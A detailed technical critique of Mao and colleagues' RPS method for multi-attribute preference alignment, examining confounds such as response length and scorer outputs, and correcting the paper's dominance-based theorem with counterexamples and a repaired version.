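The setting from the main experiment works best for every model. With most other settings, the DPO model does slightly worse with RPS than without it. Mao and colleagues explain that a small radius gives too little variety, while a large one includes preferences too different from the target. They chose 30° after preliminary trials. If those trials used the same prompts, they could have picked a setting that did well partly by chance.

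This explanation doesn't fully account for the SFT model's uneven results. Suppose scores are normally distributed and RPS responses are slightly better than baseline responses on average. If both methods go from three candidates to five, a win rate of 56.4% should rise only to about 57%. If the whole advantage came from a wider spread of scores, it should rise to about 60%. The measured rate stayed level from three candidates to four, then rose by 11 points with the fifth. A particular direction may have produced unusually good responses, or the runs may have differed in some other way.

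The paper numbers the eight directions in this test from 3 to 10, although its list of directions ends at number 8, which is 45°. The averages for k = 5 nearly match those in the main experiment (both are 60.8% for the DPA model), so these are probably the same directions under an older numbering.

### Does poor coverage explain the gains?

Mao and colleagues attribute the gains to the preference coverage gap, where they argue that neighbouring directions avoid some of the loss in quality. Their experiment can test this explanation only indirectly, and their theorem assumes that the neighbours produce better scores than the target.

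Training on directions apparently made the model respond badly to high verbosity weights, and RPS corrected part of the problem. The best evidence comes from UltraFeedback, where the SFT model's win rate under GPT-4o-mini stayed between 51.7% and 52.4% at every angle. The DPA model, which is the same model after training on directions, rose from 55.1% at 10° to 69.1% at 45°.

The opposite happened on HelpSteer2, where the SFT model gained far more than the DPA model at 45°. The SFT model was never trained to follow directions, so distance from a training range cannot explain why its win rate rose from 52.1% at 10° to 94.3% at 45°. The DPO model had no training on directions either, yet it gained little on any dataset.

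Mao and colleagues suggest that the SFT model benefits most because it was not trained on preferences, and that the DPO model may already be robust. They also say that the angle affects both models less than it affects the DPA model. This is wrong for the SFT model on HelpSteer2, where its win rate rises more steeply than any other in the experiment.

With a radius of 30°, the neighbours of a 45° target run from 15° to 75°, all outside DPA's training range. Those below 45° are closer to that range than the target is, but those above 45° are farther away. In the model card, Wang, the model's developer, recommends a helpfulness weight of at least 71, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 45°. A neighbourhood that extends equally on both sides of the target would therefore include prompts that Wang advises against.

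The experiment also used a shorter system prompt than the model card's, which describes the assistant as respectful, honest and harmless as well as helpful. Both methods used the shorter prompt, so it did not directly favour RPS. But if it made the DPA model worse at following weights, RPS could have had more errors to correct.

### Does response length explain them?

Another possible explanation is that RPS selects longer responses. Only the judge's weights need to change for this to produce a larger win rate at larger angles. Suppose RPS returns a response that scores 10 points higher for verbosity and 3 points lower for helpfulness than the baseline's. Its advantage in the weighted score is

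at 10°: 0.98 × (−3) + 0.17 × 10 = −1.2

at 45°: 0.71 × (−3) + 0.71 × 10 = +4.9

The same pair of responses would be a loss for RPS at 10° and a win at 45°, even if the baseline got no worse.

The gain at 45° would still be real, because a user with that preference does want more detail. But asking for a long answer in ordinary words might be a much simpler remedy.

For the DPA model, poor coverage and length may be parts of the same explanation. If the size of the verbosity weight affects response length but its sign does not, a weight of 71 leads to short answers, while the neighbour at 15°, with a weight of 26, allows longer ones. RPS can then choose a longer answer, and its advantage grows with the angle. Comparing response lengths at −45° and 45° would test this.

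Mao and colleagues print one example for each model at 45°, and two of these show why length and quality need separate checks. When asked for synonyms of "beautiful", the DPO model gave ten under the baseline and fifty under RPS. Mao and colleagues call the longer list clearly superior for a user who values verbosity. But that list ends with a remark about the "weightage" of each synonym, which suggests that the model mistook the weights in its instructions for part of the question.

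In the other example, a user asked the SFT model to "explain master slave replication nsql". The user probably meant NoSQL, a family of databases, but both responses explained NSQ, a messaging system, so probably neither was helpful. GPT-4o-mini preferred the RPS response, and Mao and colleagues praise its technical detail.

The human judgements do not rule out a length effect, because people can prefer longer answers without being told to. Wang, Lin and colleagues describe evidence that people and language models sometimes prefer more verbose answers of similar quality. They note that AlpacaEval, a benchmark that uses a language model as judge, changed its scoring to account for length.

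The time measurements do not settle the question either. Mao and colleagues report that generating 1,000 responses with the SFT model took 4.6702 hours with either method, so the two times differ by less than 0.01%. Random variation should make two separate sets of responses differ by more than that. If the standard deviation of response length is half the average, the total lengths would typically differ by about 2%. The match suggests that every generation ran for a fixed number of tokens or that the two figures are not separate measurements. The measurements do show that RPS does not add much time, since choosing the directions takes less than a millisecond.

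Mao and colleagues may also have used the wrong scorer output for verbosity. According to Wang's model card for the reward model, the sixth output is UltraFeedback's overall quality score, not verbosity. The card's example, a list of nine synonyms for "beautiful", received 36 for verbosity and 64 for overall quality. If the code used the sixth output, both methods selected responses at 45° by adding helpfulness to overall quality, while the judge gave half the weight to verbosity. Any difference in length would then come mainly from the prompts. The released code should show which output Mao and colleagues used.

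### Controls

The experiment controls for several obvious alternatives. Both methods use the same number of candidates and the same scorer, and the order in which the judge sees the responses is random. The second judge and the human study make it unlikely that the largest gains are peculiar to GPT-4o-mini. But other comparisons are needed to find out why RPS works:

- **Response length.** Reporting the length of the selected responses, and comparing pairs of similar length, would show how much of the gain remains when neither response is longer.
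- **Ordinary words.** The baseline could draw five responses to a plain request for a helpful and detailed answer. If it did as well as RPS, the numerical instruction would be the main problem.
- **One neighbour.** Drawing all five responses at 15° and selecting by the 45° target would separate the benefit of a better direction from the benefit of using several.
- **Familiar directions.** If poor coverage is the cause, RPS should help the DPA model much less at targets well inside its training range, such as −20°.
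- **Temperature.** Five draws at the target with a well-chosen temperature would be a stronger baseline.

The one-neighbour test matters most for using the method. If 15° gives better responses than 45° for almost every prompt, a developer could replace the user's weights with those at 15° and use them to generate all five responses. Sampling several directions is more useful when the best one varies by prompt, because the user doesn't have to know in advance which one the model will follow.

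## What the neighbouring-directions theorem proves

Mao and colleagues also offer a theorem in support of RPS. For the same number of candidates, k, it states that

E[best of k responses from neighbouring directions] > E[best of k responses from the target direction]

Both sides use the target score v · r, where v is the target direction and r is the response's reward vector.

### How the claim changed

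Mao and colleagues called their strategy "provably superior" to the baseline in their October 2025 abstract, but such a result can hold only under certain conditions. If a model follows the target direction perfectly but misreads all the neighbouring ones, the baseline does better.

In the abstract of the version that ICLR accepted, Mao and colleagues state two conditions that they call mild: nearby directions must correspond to better-trained regions of the model, and scores must change smoothly as the direction turns. In the body of the revised paper, they call the theorem a "conditional theoretical justification", but they still list a proof of superiority among the contributions in the introduction.

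The body states the conditions more exactly. Let yᵢ be a response written under the neighbouring direction vᵢ, and let y be one written under the target v. If vᵢ is closer than v to the average training direction, Mao and colleagues assume that

E[vᵢ · r(yᵢ)] > E[v · r(y)]

This compares two averages, and each response is scored by the direction that produced it. The other condition, local consistency, is that a neighbour's response gets almost the same score from the target direction as from its own:

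v · r(yᵢ) ≈ vᵢ · r(yᵢ)

### The proof

The proof relies on stochastic dominance, which requires the neighbour to have at least as large a share of responses above every score threshold as the target direction. For example, if 30% of the target direction's responses score above 80, at least 30% of the neighbour's must too.

For a single prompt, let F(s) be the probability that a target-direction response has a target score of s or less, and let Fᵢ(s) be the same probability for a response from neighbour i. The proof then has five steps:

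1. By the two conditions, each neighbour's responses have a higher average target score than the target direction's own responses.
2. Each neighbour therefore dominates the target: Fᵢ(s) ≤ F(s) for every s, with a strict inequality over some interval.
3. The responses are independent, so the best RPS response scores s or less with probability F₁(s) × … × Fₖ(s). For the baseline, the probability is F(s)ᵏ.
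4. Each factor in the RPS product is at most F(s), so the product is at most F(s)ᵏ.
5. For scores that are never negative, the expected best score is the integral of 1 − P(best ≤ s) over all s from 0 upwards. RPS has the smaller P(best ≤ s), so it has the larger expected best score.

The last three steps are correct. Separate runs of the model are independent once the prompt and the directions are fixed. Negative scores are not a problem because the ratings run from 0 to 100 and the targets in the experiment have positive weights, and adding a constant would remove any that did occur. The strict inequality carries through because F(s) must be positive wherever Fᵢ(s) is less than F(s).

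The errors are in the first two steps. The counterexamples and repairs that follow were worked out here and are not in the paper.

### A higher average is not enough

A distribution can have a higher average and still be less likely to produce very high scores. Suppose scores are normally distributed, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for the target direction, and mean 0.3 and standard deviation 0.5 for every neighbour. Each neighbour scores above 0 more often than the target does (73% against 50%), but above 1 less often (8% against 16%).

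| k | Expected best, neighbours | Expected best, target |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.72 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 0.88 | 1.16 |
| 16 | 1.18 | 1.77 |

The neighbours do better with one or two candidates and worse with three or more. The experiment used five, and with that many the theorem's conclusion is false, even though the neighbours have the higher average and local consistency could hold exactly.

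Better training could produce this pattern. DPA trains the model on the best of 16 responses, which teaches it to imitate its own best responses. If scores are normally distributed, the best of 16 varies only a little more than half as much as a single draw. Directions near the training range may therefore give responses that are better on average and more alike.

In the appendix of the revised paper, Mao and colleagues avoid the problem by assuming dominance instead of deriving it from the averages. This condition is much stronger. For instance, one normal distribution can dominate another only if their standard deviations are equal. If the distribution functions crossed far out in the upper tail, the best of five would hardly be affected, but the proof as written does not allow for such a crossing.

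### Scores from different directions

The dominance that the appendix assumes is between scores that each response gets from its own direction. RPS, however, selects by target score. Suppose a model always writes a response with a helpfulness of 85 and a verbosity of 20 under a 15° instruction, and one with 60 and 60 under a 45° instruction. If the user's target is 45°, the scores are

neighbour's response, scored at 15°: 0.97 × 85 + 0.26 × 20 = 87.3

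target's response, scored at 45°: 0.71 × 60 + 0.71 × 60 = 84.9

neighbour's response, scored at 45°: 0.71 × 85 + 0.71 × 20 = 74.2

The weights shown are rounded. The neighbour is ahead by 2.4 points when scored by its own direction, so the assumption holds, but it is behind by 10.6 points when scored by the user's direction. Adding more candidates of the same kind would not change that deficit.

Own-direction scores also depend on where each scale starts. If the reward model added 10 points to every verbosity score, every target score at 45° would rise by the same amount, so the user would see no difference. But the neighbour's own-direction score would rise to 89.9 and the target's to 91.9, and the assumption would fail. Since an arbitrary constant can change whether the assumption holds, the assumption does not describe how well the model was trained in a region.

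Local consistency is supposed to connect the two kinds of score. Mao and colleagues point out that the difference between them is automatically bounded if reward vectors have a limited length. For an angle Δ between the neighbour and the target,

|vᵢ · r − v · r| ≤ |vᵢ − v| × |r| = 2 sin(Δ/2) × |r|

The bound is correct, but it does not make the difference small. Let R be the greatest possible length of a reward vector and θ the largest angle at which RPS takes neighbours. If every neighbour dominates the target by own-direction scores, what follows is

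E[best, RPS] ≥ E[best, baseline] − 2 sin(θ/2) × R

This limits how much RPS can lose. It shows a gain only if the neighbours' own-direction advantage is larger than the term subtracted at the end. The table gives the size of that term for two ratings between 0 and 100, where R is 141. The last column gives a tighter limit for a 45° target, which holds because neither rating can be negative.

| Angle from the target | Loss as a share of R | Loss in points | Tighter limit at 45°, in points |
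|---|---|---|---|
| 5° | 0.09 | 12 | 6 |
| 10° | 0.17 | 25 | 11 |
| 20° | 0.35 | 49 | 20 |
| 30° | 0.52 | 73 | 26 |

At the 30° radius that Mao and colleagues used, even the tighter limit is twice the 13 points that the neighbour's response lost in the example. The worst case, a response with a helpfulness of 100 and a verbosity of 0, is unlikely, so typical losses should be smaller, by an amount that depends on the model's responses.

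### Evidence for local consistency

To test local consistency, Mao and colleagues rotated preference directions by 5° and 10° on HelpSteer2 and correlated the old scores with the new ones. In the text they report correlations of about 0.98–0.99 for both angles, but their appendix table gives 0.93–0.96 at 10°. They report no correlations at 30°, the radius of the main experiment.

Some extrapolation is possible because every score combines the same two ratings. If each successive 10° turn has the same correlation c, three of them in a row have a correlation of

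4c³ − 3c

The text's figures would then give a correlation of 0.82–0.91 at 30°, but the table's would give 0.43–0.66. Near 0.91, the neighbour's score is a fair guide to the target score, but near 0.43 the two scores would often rank a pair of responses differently. The correlation may not stay constant from one turn to the next, so it would be better to measure it at 30° than to rely on either set of figures.

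Even a high correlation would not complete the theorem. If turning the direction lowered every response's score by exactly 13 points, the correlation would be 1, but the neighbours could go from ahead of the target to behind it. The result may also depend on how the prompts were combined. Responses to easy prompts tend to score high and responses to hard ones low under any direction, which raises the correlation over a whole dataset. But selection compares responses to the same prompt, where the correlation could be much lower.

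Mao and colleagues acknowledge that local consistency can fail, for example when preferences change abruptly with the angle, as with a hard safety threshold, or when the radius is so large that the directions are no longer close. In those cases, they write, RPS is a heuristic without a formal guarantee. They do not say at what angle the guarantee is lost.

The paper's results also suggest that consistency does not limit the method at 30°. A 20° radius allows smaller losses, yet it gave lower win rates for all three models. The theorem cannot explain this, because under its conditions every neighbour within the radius counts as better than the target.

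### Neighbours on the far side

The assumption about training covers only neighbours that are closer than the target to the average training direction, but the proof applies it to all neighbours, including the half on the far side of the target from DPA's training range. If performance gets worse with distance, as Mao and colleagues argue, that half should be worse than the target.

The difficulty remains with more attributes. The proposed neighbours then come in pairs, tilted away from the target in opposite directions. If the target is within 90° of the average training direction, at most one neighbour in each pair can be closer to that average than the target is, so with ten attributes at most 9 of the 18 neighbours can be. According to the appendix, this arrangement does not by itself ensure dominance.

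A developer who knows the training range could take neighbours only from the near side, which for a 45° target would mean directions between 15° and 45°. The procedure would then match the assumption, but Mao and colleagues did not test this version.

The condition has no clear meaning for the DPO and SFT models, because they have no average training direction to be near. RPS may still work for them because one wording of the instruction happens to suit them better than another, but the theorem does not explain why a direction close to the target should have the better wording.

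### A repaired theorem

Assuming dominance directly on target scores makes the theorem correct. For a fixed prompt and independent responses, suppose that every neighbour satisfies

Fᵢ(s) ≤ F(s) for every s

where both sides use the target direction to score the responses. Steps 3 to 5 of the original proof then show that RPS has an expected best score at least as high as the baseline's. The difference is strict if at least one neighbour has a strict inequality over some interval. The theorem no longer needs local consistency, since no score has to be converted from one direction to another.

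It is also possible to allow some neighbours to be worse than the target. The inequality of arithmetic and geometric means, which explained the benefit of varied prompts, gives

F₁(s) × … × Fₖ(s) ≤ ([F₁(s) + … + Fₖ(s)] / k)ᵏ

It is therefore enough that the average of the Fᵢ(s) is at most F(s) at every threshold s, which means that a response from a randomly chosen neighbour is at least as likely as a target-direction response to exceed any given score.

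Suppose a response from the target direction exceeds some useful threshold 20% of the time. RPS draws one response from the target, one from each of two near-side neighbours that succeed 40% of the time, and one from each of two far-side neighbours that succeed 5% of the time. The average success rate is 22%, above the target's 20%, so the condition holds at this threshold. All five RPS responses fall short 26% of the time, compared with 33% for the baseline. If the near neighbours succeed only 25% of the time, the average drops to 16%, and all five fall short 41% of the time. Drawing all five responses from near neighbours that succeed 40% of the time would cut the failure rate to 8%.

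This version shows that RPS can work with a neighbourhood that contains a few bad directions, if the others are good enough to make up for them. The system need not know in advance which ones are bad.

### What someone would have to measure

A researcher would apply the repaired theorem by drawing many responses to the same prompt under the target and under each neighbour, scoring them all by the target direction, and comparing how often each set exceeds each threshold. High thresholds matter most, because the best of five candidates from the target direction has an even chance of scoring in the top 13% of single responses from that direction. All five fall below the median response only 3% of the time, so a disadvantage among poor responses has little effect on the best score.

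A share of 13% estimated from 100 responses has a standard error of about 3.4 percentage points. Matching that precision for a target and five other directions would require 600 responses for a single prompt.

Pooling scores across prompts before checking for dominance would take less work but can give the wrong answer. Suppose there are two equally common prompts and every response scores either 0 or 1. Under the target direction, half the responses to each prompt score 1. Under the neighbours, every response to one prompt scores 1, but only 2% of the responses to the other do. Across both prompts, 51% of responses score 1 under the neighbours and 50% under the target, so the neighbours dominate in the pooled scores. But the expected best of five is only 0.55 for the neighbours, compared with 0.97 for the target. All five draws at the difficult prompt usually fail, and extra successes at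 the easy one don't raise the best score.

The theorem's conclusion is much easier to test than its conditions. RPS and the baseline both calculate target scores to select a response, so comparing the average scores of their selected responses over all prompts would show directly whether the inequality held in Mao and colleagues' experiment. The paper reports win rates from language models and people instead.

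Checking dominance would still be useful when a developer wants to predict performance at untested pool sizes. If dominance holds for every neighbour, RPS is guaranteed to do at least as well at any k, whereas a comparison of averages at k = 5 applies only to that pool size.

### Does the gain grow with more candidates?

In a corollary, Mao and colleagues claim that the advantage of RPS increases with k. This is false in general, even if dominance holds. Suppose target scores lie between 0 and 1, with a distribution function of x for the baseline and x² for every neighbour. Each RPS response is then as good as the best of two baseline responses, so RPS with k candidates does as well as the baseline with 2k:

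E[best, RPS] − E[best, baseline] = 2k/(2k + 1) − k/(k + 1)

| k | Baseline | RPS | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 2 | 0.667 | 0.800 | 0.133 |
| 5 | 0.833 | 0.909 | 0.076 |
| 16 | 0.941 | 0.970 | 0.029 |

The gain shrinks because both methods approach the same maximum. Even if an extra RPS response is better than an extra baseline response, it may improve its pool by less, because the RPS pool already has a better response to beat. The proof in the appendix leaves this out, so its conclusion that the RPS pool must improve by more does not follow. Here a second candidate adds 0.167 to the baseline's expected best but only 0.133 to that of RPS.

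Other distributions behave differently. If the neighbours' scores are normal with the same spread as the target's and a mean 0.3 higher, the gain is 0.3 for every k. If scores are exponentially distributed, with a mean of 1 for the target and 1.3 for the neighbours, the gain rises from 0.3 for one candidate to about 0.7 for five. The shape of the upper tail determines which case applies. On a scale that stops at 100, the gain must eventually shrink as k grows if both methods can produce responses close to 100.

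Mao and colleagues measured higher win rates with five directions than with three, but this does not show whether the expected gain also rose, because one can change without the other. In the table's example, RPS beats the baseline exactly two thirds of the time at every k, while its lead in expected score falls as k grows.

According to the corollary, the gain also grows with the quality of the neighbours. This part is correct, because replacing every neighbour's score distribution with one that dominates it cannot lower the expected best score of RPS and does not change the baseline.

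### Reward-model scores and true reward

Every version of the theorem, including the repaired one, concerns reward-model scores. Neighbouring directions can dominate on those scores because they produce more responses that the reward model overrates. In the earlier example, 1% of responses have a score of 1 but a true reward of 0. Suppose that 5% of the neighbours' responses are overrated in this way.

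| Best of five | Average score | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Target direction, 1% overrated | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Neighbouring directions, 5% overrated | 0.81 | 0.58 |

The neighbours are more likely than the target to exceed every threshold up to the maximum, so the repaired theorem applies and correctly predicts a higher score, but the user gets a worse response. Only Mao and colleagues' assumption that the reward model is well calibrated excludes such cases. Replacing v · r with the true reward in the dominance condition would give a theorem about what the user receives, but checking that condition would require people to judge responses from the target and from every neighbour.
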